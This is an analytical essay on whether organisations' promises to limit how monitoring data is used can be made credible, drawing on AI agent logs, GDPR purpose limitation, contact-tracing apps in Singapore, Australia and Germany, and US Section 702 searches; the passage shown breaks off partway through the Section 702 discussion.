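# Can limits on how AI monitoring outputs get used be made credible?

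## What a use limit promises and why it may not last

Organisations that monitor AI systems or the people who work with them usually promise to use the resulting records only for a stated purpose, such as security, safety or billing. Such a rule is called a use limit. The records tend to hold much more than the stated purpose requires. One example is the log of an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages.

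A programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to repair a failing test. The agent proposes four commands. She approves two, refuses one and dismisses the last request without answering it. If her employer has switched on the export described in Anthropic's documentation, it logs her request and each of these responses with a timestamp. The entry for her request gives its length, and also its full wording if the employer has turned on that setting, which is off by default. The entry for each command shows whether she allowed it once, allowed it permanently, refused it or dismissed the question. A separate counter totals the time she spent typing and reading. If she signed in with a Claude account, the log also includes her email address. The export sends all of this data to a system the employer chooses, and none of it to Anthropic. The employer's log of the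 agent's activity is therefore also a record of what the programmer did and when.

Other products work similarly. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), every change that its coding agent makes to a project links permanently to the full session log. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes audit records that identify the person who started the agent. Administrators can view 180 days of these records and can also filter sessions by that person. Anthropic tells customers of Cowork, its agent for office work, that they can reconstruct everything the agent did in response to a single prompt, and the log includes the human approvals.

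There is good reason to keep such logs, because an agent can delete files or leak data, and somebody then has to find out who told it to. But the documentation for Claude Code describes using the same stream of data for security audits, cost tracking by team or individual, and productivity reports. All of these uses are available from the first day, and only the employer's own rules keep data collected for one from being used for another.

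A monitoring output is anything a monitoring system produces, from raw logs, screenshots and transcripts to scores, flags and summaries. The holder is the company or public body that has these outputs and could use them. A secondary use is any use for a purpose other than the one the holder stated when collecting them. A use limit is credible when the people monitored have good reason to expect the holder to keep it even when breaking it becomes attractive. Governments and companies promised use limits for toll cameras, cockpit recorders and contact-tracing apps long before anyone promised them for AI agents, and some of those promises lasted much better than others.

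### What the monitoring produces

| Monitoring output | Usual stated purpose | Secondary uses that it makes easy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and full transcripts | Debugging, security audit | Discipline, litigation, police inquiries, training of AI models |
| Approvals, refusals and dismissed requests | Tracing who allowed a harmful action | Performance review, blame after an accident |
| Counts of prompts, cost and active time | Budgeting | Quotas, performance review |
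| Screenshots and recorded clicks | Security | Attendance checks, discipline, training of AI agents |
| Scores and summaries written by a model | Research, finding risky sessions | Ranking staff, promotion and dismissal |
| Safety flags | Stopping harmful use | Referral to the police, litigation |
| Reasoning traces (the text an AI model writes while working out what to do) | Spotting misbehaviour by the model | Training of the model, litigation |

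Performance review is the least hypothetical of these uses. Firms increasingly track their employees' use of AI and include it in evaluations, according to *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies a large medical-device company that required roughly 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal assistant. The monthly counts bunched at the threshold, and 31 percent of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. When the company lowered the target to 100, query volume fell by 30 percent, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about nine-tenths of the fall. So the count stopped being a good measure of use once employees had to hit a number. Identifying those queries presumably also required someone, the researchers if not the firm, to examine what employees had typed, so a rule about quantity led to monitoring of content.

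Transcripts support much finer judgements than counts do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. A model read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and which of the two tended to correct the other. Other classifiers inferred the user's occupation (successfully in about 70 percent of sessions), divided the session's decisions between person and agent, and judged whether the person had achieved what they set out to do. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool and published aggregates. But the method would work just as well on one named employee, so an employer with full transcripts could obtain an appraisal that nobody mentioned when the logging began. That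 appraisal could easily be unfair, because the ratings apply to the task rather than the person. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

Approval logs can show roughly how attentively a person supervises an agent, even if they contain no text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic took the first figure as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, and has since made an automatic check the default on several of its subscription plans, which should leave fewer human approvals in the logs. Where a person still approves actions, that person's approval rate is a rough measure of their attention. If an agent wiped a customer's database, someone would very likely look at it.

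There is little evidence that employers already punish people over such records. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, points out that Microsoft copies workplace Copilot prompts and answers into a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search. He also describes a woman without a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write her witness statement, which her opponent then used against her. But as of September 2026 he knew of no proven case of an employer disciplining someone for what they had typed into an enterprise AI tool. This is one newsletter writer's survey, and disciplinary proceedings are mostly private, so the absence of a known case is only weak evidence that there are none.

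### Function creep and purpose limitation

Function creep is the usual name for the spread of a system or its data to purposes beyond the original one. *Function creep and privacy*, a study in the repository of the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, distinguishes between adding new functions to a system built for another purpose and linking a system's data to another system with a different purpose. An employer that linked its agent logs to its personnel database would be doing the second, without altering the logs.

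*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system is properly there to do. Suppose a security team searches the agent log after an incident. The finance department then asks for costs per person, since the data are already there, and a year later a manager brings the per-person figures to an appraisal meeting. Each step looks like a little more of the same, so the change is hard to perceive, but by the end the security log has become a personnel file. The change is contestable because people would have wanted to argue about it had they recognised it. Koops uses this to separate function creep from innovation, which may change a system just as much. With creep, part of the complaint is that nobody acknowledged that the change needed discussing.

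On a strict reading, then, an employer that openly announces a new use of old logs has not engaged in function creep. The wider sense of the term, which also covers sudden and open changes, is more useful for judging promises, because the people in the logs lose their protection however the change is made.

Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, argues instead that the idea of creep is misleading because developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. On this view, new uses are normal, and calling them exceptions suggests a degree of control that nobody has. A system that manages access to a company's premises can track attendance the next month and check for face masks the month after. The argument is a useful corrective to the assumption that a system will stay as it is unless something goes wrong. But as a general law it would mean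 that no limit can hold, and courts do sometimes make a holder keep its word.

The legal rule they apply in Europe is purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law, holders must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. The important word is "incompatible". A new purpose is not automatically a forbidden one. Unless the person has consented or a law provides for the new use, the holder must carry out a compatibility test under Article 6(4), which has five factors:

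- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, in particular the relationship between the holder and the people concerned
- the nature of the data, with special care for sensitive categories
- the possible consequences for those people
- the existence of safeguards such as encryption

The regulation attaches no weights to these factors, and the holder makes the first assessment itself. Two Irish cases that the barrister Morgane Conaty compares show how much room this leaves. In the first, which Conaty (2022), in *Subjects’ data and GDPR*, discusses at length, a hospice found threatening graffiti in its staff tearoom and went through its camera footage to find the culprit. The footage showed an employee, Mr Doolin, taking unauthorised breaks, and the hospice disciplined him for that. Signs beside the cameras gave health and safety and crime prevention as the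 only purposes. Ireland's Data Protection Commission saw no further processing in this at all, and a first court agreed with it. The High Court then took the opposite view, and the Court of Appeal upheld the High Court: the hospice had used security footage for an incompatible purpose, because nothing had given Mr Doolin reason to expect it. (Had the camera caught him carving the graffiti, discipline would have been compatible with security.)

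In the second case, an emergency-vehicle driver claimed overtime, and his employer checked the claim against records from its dispatch system, which existed to make efficient use of drivers. No written policy allowed this. The Commission still found the use compatible, mainly because the claim form asked for dispatch numbers, so drivers knew that the employer checked claims. It also mattered that the employer had a duty to verify claims and had no other data for doing so.

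The Doolin case predates the GDPR, but Conaty expects its reasoning to carry over. Both cases were decided on what the employees could reasonably expect. That test is sensible, but the holder does much to shape those expectations. While the graffiti investigation was still under way, the hospice rewrote its camera policy to permit disciplinary use of anything it saw while viewing footage for security. The new wording did not save its case against Mr Doolin, but it would presumably make the next employee's complaint much harder. An employer that introduces agent logs for security today and adds AI usage to the appraisal form next year could try the same argument. The expectation that protected Mr Doolin would be gone, though the employer would still need a legal basis and would still have to treat its staff fairly.

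### The commitment problem

A promise to limit use can fail even if it was made in good faith. When the holder makes the promise, the data do not exist yet, the gains from misusing them are hypothetical, and the holder wants something in return, such as the cooperation of staff or the passage of a law. Later, the data exist, the holder already has what it wanted, and someone has an urgent and possibly good reason to look. Keeping the promise now means giving up a real benefit. This is the commitment problem, an example of what economists call time inconsistency.

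Sweden provides an unusually well-documented example, which the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi traces in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). A law from the early 1970s permitted preventive phone tapping, with a court order, of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not safely send back. It usually applied to no more than three people a year. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the measure to others and called further exceptions "out of the question". In 1989 a second inquiry, looking at surveillance for serious crime in general, found the idea hardly thinkable. There is little reason to doubt their sincerity, since they rejected an extension so soon after the assassination of a head of government. But after the attacks of 11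 September 2001 and those in Madrid and London, an act of 2007 gave the Swedish security service a much wider mandate for preventive surveillance, and the government defended it by citing the old law as a precedent.

A simple test helps to show what can keep a promise in place under this kind of pressure. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A use limit holds while

G ≤ p × L + C

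where G is the holder's gain from breaking the limit, p is the chance that someone detects the breach, L is the holder's loss if that happens (fines, lawsuits, departing customers or staff), and C is the cost of making the forbidden use possible in the first place, for instance by rebuilding a system that cannot search by name.

Suppose p is 0.1, L is 50 and C is 0. The expected cost of breaking the limit is then 5, so the limit holds when the gain G is 2. If a crisis raises G to 20, the limit breaks, even though the holder is no less honest and the penalty is the same. Outside audits that raised p to 0.5 would bring the expected cost to 25 and restore the limit. A design that raised C to 16 would also restore it, by bringing the expected cost to 21. Heavier penalties alone are a weak remedy when detection is rare. With p still at 0.1, L would have to rise from 50 to more than 200. Deleting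 the data reduces G to zero, even in a crisis, because the holder has nothing left to misuse.

On the right-hand side, L is less reliable than C because it depends much more on people's attitudes. Courts, customers and voters must still want to punish the breach, and the emergency that raises G may well make them forgiving. A limit can also hold without being credible, because the people monitored have to estimate these quantities themselves, often with little information. Kornweitz describes a case in which that estimate alone caused harm. The World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics firm with ties to intelligence agencies. The Programme said Palantir had no access to that database. Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared for their safety, because the Assad government might now take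 them for people who supplied data to the Americans.

The test also leaves out ways a limit can end without a breach by the party that made the promise. When a company changes owners or a government loses an election, the new holder of the data can have different aims, so its G may be large even if the old holder's was small. A court, police force or agency can also force the holder to hand over the data, whatever it promised. The inequality describes a choice that the holder may not have in that case.

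The last is a lawful change to the rule. Once the new use is legal, there is no breach to detect or punish, so p × L disappears and the limit survives only while G ≤ C. The hospice's new camera policy was a small example, and Swedish signals intelligence provides a larger one. When the defence radio agency gained access to cross-border cables in 2008, the government kept the police from directing its work. In 2013 the national police and the security service gained that power, on condition that they received no reports on matters under criminal investigation. By 2019 the government had found the condition impractical and removed it, leaving a narrower rule that the two bodies could not use the information in criminal investigations. Naarttijärvi calls such changes "safeguard rollbacks". The official purpose stays almost the same while the protections around it weaken, and few people notice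 because the details are so technical.

### Copying, bundling and who oversees the overseer

If penalties can fade and rules can change, an alternative is to build limits into the system itself. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines structured transparency as the extent to which a system enforces standards, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. A secret ballot, for example, lets everyone learn the total without learning how a neighbour voted. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it. A use limit has the same aim, and Trask and colleagues name three difficulties in achieving it.

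The copy problem is the most basic. Once someone receives information, no technical measure restricts what they do with it, though they may face legal or social penalties. Agent logs are designed to be easy to copy. GitHub, for example, is trialling a feature that lets large customers stream the full text of requests and responses to their own systems, where the 180-day window on GitHub's audit page doesn't apply. In the inequality, C is close to zero for the recipient of a copy. Deletion also becomes much less reassuring, because it has to reach every copy.

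The bundling problem is that the one fact somebody needs usually comes attached to others. A barman only needs to know that a customer is old enough, but a driver's licence also shows him a name and address, and a birth date cut out of the card wouldn't convince him. Surveillance video has the same problem, as Mr Doolin found. Claude Code's default settings partly avoid it by recording the length of a prompt but not its text. But an investigator who wants to know why an agent deleted a database will probably need the text, which will also show whatever else the programmer wrote.

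Appointing someone to watch the holder could address both difficulties, but it creates the recursive oversight problem: the overseer must see the data to check their use, and so becomes another party, often a better-informed one, that could misuse them. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds a fourth difficulty, the edit problem. A party that stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. The access log, which records who searched the monitoring outputs, when, and for what stated reason, has this problem if the holder keeps it and can change it. An auditor who finds no misuse in such a log has learned little, and p in the inequality is lower than it looks.

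Trask and colleagues are fairly optimistic about two of their three difficulties. Cryptographic tools can let one party verify a single fact without seeing the rest, or let an auditor run an agreed test on data the auditor never reads. Monitors designed to reveal only part of what they observe apply the same idea. Trask and colleagues think the copy problem can't be fully solved with technology, so law and social pressure are also needed. They also make clear that a flow of information can be enforced without being a good one. A firm could analyse its users' behaviour in perfectly encrypted form, without seeing any individual record, and still use the results to manipulate them. Similarly, an employer that lists "performance management" among the stated purposes of its agent logs can comply fully with its use limit and still grade its programmers on every prompt they dismiss.

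## Contact-tracing apps: a promise, a statute and a design

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments asked people to let their phones record whom they had been near or which places they had visited. Contact tracers try to find people who have been close to an infected person so they can isolate before infecting others. An app can record contacts that people might not remember, such as a stranger at the next table in a restaurant. But police could use the same record to find out who was in the restaurant, so governments promised to use the data only for contact tracing. These promises were similar, but what backed them varied widely.

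| App | What it recorded | Who was meant to read it with names attached | What backed the limit at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether (Singapore) | Other users' phones nearby | Health ministry, after an infected user uploaded the data | Ministers' statements |
| COVIDSafe (Australia) | Other users' phones nearby | State health officials, after an infected user agreed to an upload | Ministerial order with criminal penalties, soon replaced by an act of parliament |
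| SafeWA (Western Australia) | Venue, date and time of each visit | State health department | Government statements |
| Luca (Germany) | Venue and time of each visit | Local health office, after the venue also released its key | Federal statute and encryption |
| Corona-Warn-App (Germany) | Random codes from phones nearby | Nobody | Design of the protocol and general data-protection law |

### Singapore: a promise the minister could not keep

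TraceTogether kept its encrypted record on the user's phone, or on a wearable token for people without a suitable phone, and deleted entries after 25 days. On 5 June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told Parliament that the data "is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). About 1.5 million people had voluntarily downloaded the app by then, and he was urging more people to download it.

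Seven months later an MP asked whether the police could use the data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, replied in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) empowered them to obtain any data for a criminal investigation. The next day Balakrishnan explained in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) that officers could order a person to hand over a phone or token. He added, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

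This is compelled access, which no promise by the holder can prevent. Balakrishnan need not have acted in bad faith, since his team had published the app's source code and designed it to collect no location data. But he had made a promise on behalf of the police that only a change in the law could fulfill.

Balakrishnan was slow to correct the promise. According to Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, a member of the public asked him in late October 2020 whether the police could use the data in a murder case. His staff checked and found that the code applied and that the police had already made one request. The cabinet then spent weeks debating whether to exempt the data. Balakrishnan said he had always intended to return to Parliament, but for more than two months people were joining the programme in reliance on an assurance he knew was wrong.

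The police had made that request in a murder inquiry. Mothership's report on the Punggol Field murder (2021) dates the killing to 10 May 2020, almost four weeks before the assurance in Parliament. The police got nothing useful from the request because the suspect had not installed the app.

Encryption on the phone didn't prevent any of this. In *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021), a later reply about users who wanted to leave, Balakrishnan explained that once the government deleted a user's registration details from its server, nobody could decrypt the data that user had exchanged with other devices. This implies that the data could be decrypted as long as the server kept those details. Police with a phone and the government's cooperation could therefore hope to learn whom the phone's owner had met.

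In February 2021 Parliament replaced the promise with a law, which MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a statement from the digital ministry, sets out. Public bodies could use the data only for contact tracing or for investigating and prosecuting seven classes of serious crime:

- offences involving explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or other dangerous weapons
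- terrorism
- killing, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody where the fugitive is likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- rape and other serious sexual assault

The limit overrode other laws. An official who misused the data faced up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, or both. The law restricted the police, who could previously have asked for the data in any criminal investigation. But it still let them use the data to investigate serious crimes, which the minister had ruled out in June. People who had joined because of the original promise now had a weaker limit, though it had much stronger legal backing.

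MPs began pressing to widen the list in the same debate, asking the government to add molestation and offences against vulnerable people. Tan, in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), agreed that the data would help solve these crimes but refused to add them because they were less serious than the seven classes. He also promised that access would be logged, that the police's own Criminal Investigation Department would approve each request, and that only officers at or above a minimum rank could make one. When another MP suggested an independent channel for complaints about misuse, Balakrishnan offered an investigator within the Government Data Office, which kept all of these checks inside the government.

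As far as outsiders can tell, the new limit held. Home affairs minister K Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) says the police had made no further request by April 2022. The health ministry stopped all uploads of Bluetooth data that month, according to its *TraceTogether Data* (2023). The government reported that it had deleted the remaining personal tracing data by 1 February 2024, with one exception described in MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The police will keep the data from the murder case indefinitely, in case someone later challenges the conviction or sentence. They had obtained those data for a purpose that a minister had said did not exist, and the data were of no use in the investigation.

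### Australia: one country, two kinds of backing

Australia's federal government backed its promise with criminal penalties from the start. A ministerial order restricted use of the data when the COVIDSafe app launched in late April 2020, and less than three weeks later the Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* (2020) replaced the order. Under the act, collecting, using or disclosing the app's data was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, unless the purpose was contact tracing, running and securing the system, counting registrations, or enforcing the act. The same maximum applied to anyone who decrypted the data on a phone or required someone to install the app, for instance as a condition of employment.

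Section 94ZD was probably the most valuable part of the Australian act. It cancelled any existing Australian law that would have permitted or required a forbidden use, which closed the gap Balakrishnan had missed. Parliament could reopen that gap only through a later act that did so expressly, and the government would then have to defend the change in public. The Australian act also barred police and intelligence agencies from administering the database and required the privacy regulator to report every six months.

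The first of those reports, Information Commissioner Angelene Falk's *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2020* (2020), included a review by the inspector-general who oversees six intelligence agencies. The agencies had collected some app data along with other data that they had collected lawfully. An inspector-general's spokesperson said this could happen when agencies executed warrants, for example, according to iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months*. An agency that copies a suspect's phone also copies any app data on it. Parliament had foreseen this and allowed such collection on condition that the agency deleted the app data as soon as practicable and did not otherwise access or use it.

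The inspector-general found no evidence that any agency had decrypted, accessed or used the data. In the first six months, that finding rested largely on briefings and a review of the agencies' policies, and inspections to verify deletion were still to come. In the last review, which Falk's *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022* (2022) summarises, the inspector-general again found no evidence of use and judged that agencies were following their own rules on quarantining and deleting the data. Falk's office also checked and confirmed the final deletion. Singapore offered no comparable outside check, and Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) argued for one.

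It is harder to say how much pressure the Australian act withstood. When Falk's office inspected the eight state and territory health authorities, only three had ever taken data from the central database. Data that contact tracers seldom needed probably did not tempt detectives much either, so G in the earlier inequality may have been small all along. The three authorities had also copied app data into their own paper or electronic records, a small instance of the copy problem that Falk's staff listed among the privacy risks.

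Western Australia's SafeWA app, launched on 25 November 2020, recorded visits when people scanned a code at the door. The state government said the records would "not [be] used for any other purpose" than contact tracing, but passed no law to that effect. *When Trust Fails Purpose* (Morris and Bunn, 2023) describes what happened next. Checking in became compulsory on 5 December. On 12 December a gunman killed Nick Martin, a former motorcycle-gang leader, at a Perth racetrack. Two days later the police obtained an order for SafeWA data, and before Christmas they had records of 1,639 check-ins at the track.

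By late May 2021 the police had sought data seven times and obtained it three times, covering more than 2,400 people. The first case involved a murder that might have set off a gang war. Others concerned a stabbing, a possible quarantine breach and an assault that left someone with a cut lip. Over six months, the requests went from a case in which almost anyone would have wanted the police to look at the data to one in which hardly anyone would.

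The access was lawful. The app's privacy policy said that the health department might have to disclose data where the law required it, though few people are likely to have read the policy alongside the premier's assurance on Facebook. The police commissioner, Christopher Dawson, was also the state's emergency coordinator, and in that role he had signed the direction that made checking in compulsory. When the premier later asked the police to stop using the data, Dawson refused, replying that access was lawful unless a law expressly forbade it, as iTnews reports in *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*.

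The health department disclosed the access to the state's Auditor General in March 2021, during what had begun as a routine audit. The public found out in June. The government introduced a bill on 15 June and Parliament passed it two days later, with penalties of up to three years in prison. The act covered data collected since check-ins became compulsory and blocked any police orders still outstanding. Morris and Bunn fairly conclude that if the state could write such a law in days, it could have had one at the start. The state also already had a model, since its health chief had signed an agreement on COVIDSafe data the previous August.

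Queensland police had also obtained check-in data, and Victoria's police minister defended his force's right to do so, according to The Mandarin's *Who's been looking at your check-in data?*. There was no known police use of the data for which Parliament had overridden other laws, while similar police forces in the same country and pandemic repeatedly used data without that protection. The difference can't all be due to the statute, because a list of who entered a building is much more useful to a detective than a list of nearby phones. But Western Australian police could obtain SafeWA data without any judge or officer breaking a rule.

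### Germany: encryption with a key, and data nobody has

Luca, a privately run check-in app that many German states paid to use, relied on both a statute and encryption to limit how visitor records were used. Federal infection law forbade using the records for anything except contact tracing. The app encrypted each visit so that reading it required both the venue's key and the local health office's key.

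In late 2021 a man died after a fall at a restaurant in Mainz, and the police asked the health office for help finding witnesses. According to Luca's operator, the office simulated an infection in the system, the restaurant released its data as it would have for a real one, and the police got guests' contact details. The prosecutors later conceded that this had no legal basis and apologised. The encryption worked as designed, but it could not distinguish a real infection from a simulated one, so the limit depended on the honesty of the health office. The office had no personal stake in keeping the limit, and the police were asking it for help.

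Germany's official tracing app, Corona-Warn-App, instead used a protocol usually called exposure notification, which Apple and Google built into their phone operating systems in 2020. Slightly simplified, the protocol works as follows.

1. Every day the phone generates a new random number of 128 bits, the daily key. The key has no connection with the owner's name, telephone number or earlier keys, and it stays on the phone.
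2. From the daily key the phone calculates a series of short identifiers, one for each ten-minute interval of the day. It feeds the number of the interval into a standard cipher, using a secret derived from the daily key. The phone broadcasts the current identifier over Bluetooth and switches to a new one every quarter of an hour or so. A listener without the daily key can't tell that two identifiers came from the same phone.
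3. Other phones store the identifiers they receive, with the time and signal strength, for about two weeks. They send none of them to a server.
4. If the owner tests positive and agrees, the phone uploads its recent daily keys. A server adds them to a public list.
5. Every participating phone regularly downloads the list, recalculates the identifiers that each key would have produced, and compares them with those it has stored. If enough of them match at sufficient signal strength, the phone warns its owner.

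Each daily key produces 144 identifiers, one for every ten minutes of the day. If 1,000 infected people each upload 14 daily keys, every phone has to check 14,000 × 144, or about two million, possible identifiers. A modern phone can do this easily, so the system doesn't need a central matching service.

The central authority receives the daily keys of infected people who agreed to share them. It doesn't receive the identifiers that phones picked up, any location, or a list of who met whom, and it doesn't learn who got a warning. A detective who served an order on the authority would get only random numbers that are already public. Even in the gravest case, the request that produced 1,639 check-ins in Perth would have produced no record of anyone's movements or contacts.

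The protection has gaps. Someone with Bluetooth receivers at known places could trace an infected person's movements for a given day once that day's key became public. Police who broke into two phones could in principle check whether their owners had been close to each other, but they would have to do so within about two weeks of the encounter and repeat the work for every pair. In the inequality, C becomes large for each person rather than zero for everyone at once.

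The design also gave power to Apple and Google. They set conditions for health authorities, including a ban on collecting location data, and in 2021 they blocked an update to the English and Welsh app that would have asked infected users to share the venues they had visited. A government could not quietly add a purpose, but the companies could have done so by updating the phone's software, so people still had to trust them. Australia had passed a dedicated law for COVIDSafe, but Germany never did for its app, so it relied more on the design to limit how the data could be used.

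### What health officials gave up

Singapore considered the Apple and Google system and dropped it as unsuited to local conditions, according to the interviewer in MFA's *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (2020). Balakrishnan reasonably objected to such designs because in a decentralised anonymous system "no one really has an overall view of the data", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *Singapore aims to keep coronavirus contact tracing app voluntary, considers other devices*.

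That overall view let TraceTogether produce a preliminary list of close contacts, whom officials then telephoned and quarantined. The government credited TraceTogether and other digital tools with cutting the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than one and a half. With exposure notification, the warned person gets a message and may ignore it. Officials can't call people who have been warned or see that several infections lead back to one choir practice. They also can't count how many contacts the system reached, which makes it hard to find out whether the app is worth having.

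Apple's protocol had one advantage over TraceTogether, because Apple let it run in the background on iPhones. The phones suspended TraceTogether's Bluetooth scanning when the app was in the background, and Balakrishnan said repeated talks with Apple had produced no satisfactory solution. Some of the practical disadvantage of central designs was therefore Apple's choice and not inherent in them.

Central collection could also be very inefficient. HSS's *SafeWA turns one* (2021), an article from the state's health support service, reports that the app identified 2,500 close and casual contacts from more than 463 million check-ins, or one for about every 185,000. Police had obtained data on almost 2,500 people in the app's first six months. The low yield over the year partly reflects how little COVID-19 there was in Western Australia, since SafeWA identified 80 percent of contacts during a short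 lockdown, according to the article. Still, a holder may collect a very large number of records for each one that serves the stated purpose.

### Did broken promises drive people away?

Few people in Singapore left the programme after learning that the promise was false. Participation was 78 percent when Balakrishnan corrected himself in January 2021. Over the following month, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and 390,000 joined. By the end of April, the programme covered about 92 percent of the population over the age of six, and 1,155 people had asked to leave since it began.

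Western Australia looks similar. The Mandarin reports that use of the app was unaffected in the week after news of the police access broke. People had completed about 217 million check-ins between December 2020 and May 2021, before the news. Subtracting these from the November total leaves roughly 246 million for the next six months.

These figures are weak evidence that people still trusted the limit. Checking in was compulsory at many Western Australian venues, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison or a 50,000-dollar fine, though police had issued no fines by mid-2021. People in Singapore had other reasons to enrol, including fear of the disease. Enrolment also overstates use, as one MP hinted when he asked Balakrishnan about people who downloaded the app and then disabled it. Both governments also announced a new law within weeks of the disclosure, so we can't use the figures to separate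 the effect of the broken promise from the effect of the new laws.

Neither case measured trust directly, but it seems from the numbers that a holder can break a use limit without losing many users when those users have a lot to lose by leaving. L in the inequality then has to come from courts, regulators or legislators rather than from lost users. The Australian regulator offers a small example of this working. In its first six months of oversight it received no complaints about COVIDSafe, but it noticed that an estate agent and a sporting body seemed to be breaching the act. It contacted them, and both stopped.

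### Are short-lived apps a fair test?

Contact-tracing apps were temporary measures for a pandemic, and most monitoring has no comparable end point. COVIDSafe lasted a little over two years. Its act required the government to delete the central data when the app was no longer needed, and then repealed itself. Legislators may accept a strict limit more easily when they know it will soon end, and Balakrishnan told MPs that Singapore's law was not meant to set a precedent.

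This objection does little to weaken the evidence from the failures. Western Australian police obtained an order nine days after check-ins became compulsory, and Singapore's police made their request within months. If the schemes had lasted longer, police would only have had more opportunities to seek the data.

It has more force against the successes. COVIDSafe's limit held for two years under light pressure, which is poor evidence that a similar law would hold for twenty years, through several changes of government and a terrorist attack. The narrow limits on Swedish phone tapping lasted much longer than COVIDSafe's did before they gave way. Governments also had an unusual reason to protect the data, since contact tracing depends on cooperation and the Australian act listed public uptake as one of its aims. An employer that can require staff to use a monitored system gains much less from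 reassuring them.

In March 2024 Singapore's health minister, Ong Ye Kung, introduced a bill that made several of the government's temporary pandemic powers permanent and repealed the use limit on contact-tracing data (*Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*, 2024). He reasoned that the data were gone and that a rule written for TraceTogether would be obsolete by the next pandemic. He said the government would return to Parliament for new safeguards "if necessary". That reasoning was sensible but incomplete, because the next tracing system could start where TraceTogether did in 2020, with a minister's promise and a criminal procedure code that applies to everything.

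## US foreign-intelligence data searched for Americans

The limit on searching US foreign-intelligence data for Americans has been tested for much longer than the limits on contact-tracing apps were. Since 2008, a law known as Section 702 has let US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad. The FBI receives a share of these messages and may search them for information about Americans, but only for certain purposes. A court and government auditors oversaw that limit, and the law had an expiry date, yet FBI staff broke the limit tens of thousands of times between 2019 and 2021. Breaches have since become rare, though the FBI also now makes few such searches.

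### How Americans end up in the data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) permits agencies to target people who are not "US persons" and whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States. US persons are, roughly, Americans: citizens, permanent residents, and some companies and associations. The agency must also expect the target to have or communicate foreign intelligence, such as information about terrorism or a foreign government. It then gives an American email or telephone company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company must hand over the messages. No judge approves the individual target. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, puts the number of targets in 2025 at 349,823, 30 percent more than two years earlier.

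Suppose one of those targets, an official in a foreign ministry, exchanges emails with a cousin in Ohio. The agency may not target the cousin, but it collects both sides of the exchange. This is called incidental collection, and it is lawful. The FBI receives messages only from targets relevant to its own full national-security investigations. Those targets made up about 3 percent of all targets in 2025, or about 10,600.

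An FBI analyst who types the cousin's email address into the system that stores those messages gets whatever the cousin and the official wrote to each other. Agencies call this search a query. It collects nothing new, and the analyst doesn't need a warrant. To target the cousin directly, the government would have had to show a judge probable cause that he was an agent of a foreign power. In 2025 an estimated 49 Americans were targets under orders that required probable cause.

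### The limit and its guardians

FBI searches must meet a query standard. The Justice Department OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general, sets out its three conditions:

- The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence.
- Specific facts must make it reasonably likely that the search will find some.
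- The search terms must be narrow enough to avoid bringing up unrelated material unnecessarily.

Curiosity or a routine background check does not justify a search. But until 2024 the FBI, unlike any other agency, was also allowed to search for evidence of an ordinary crime.

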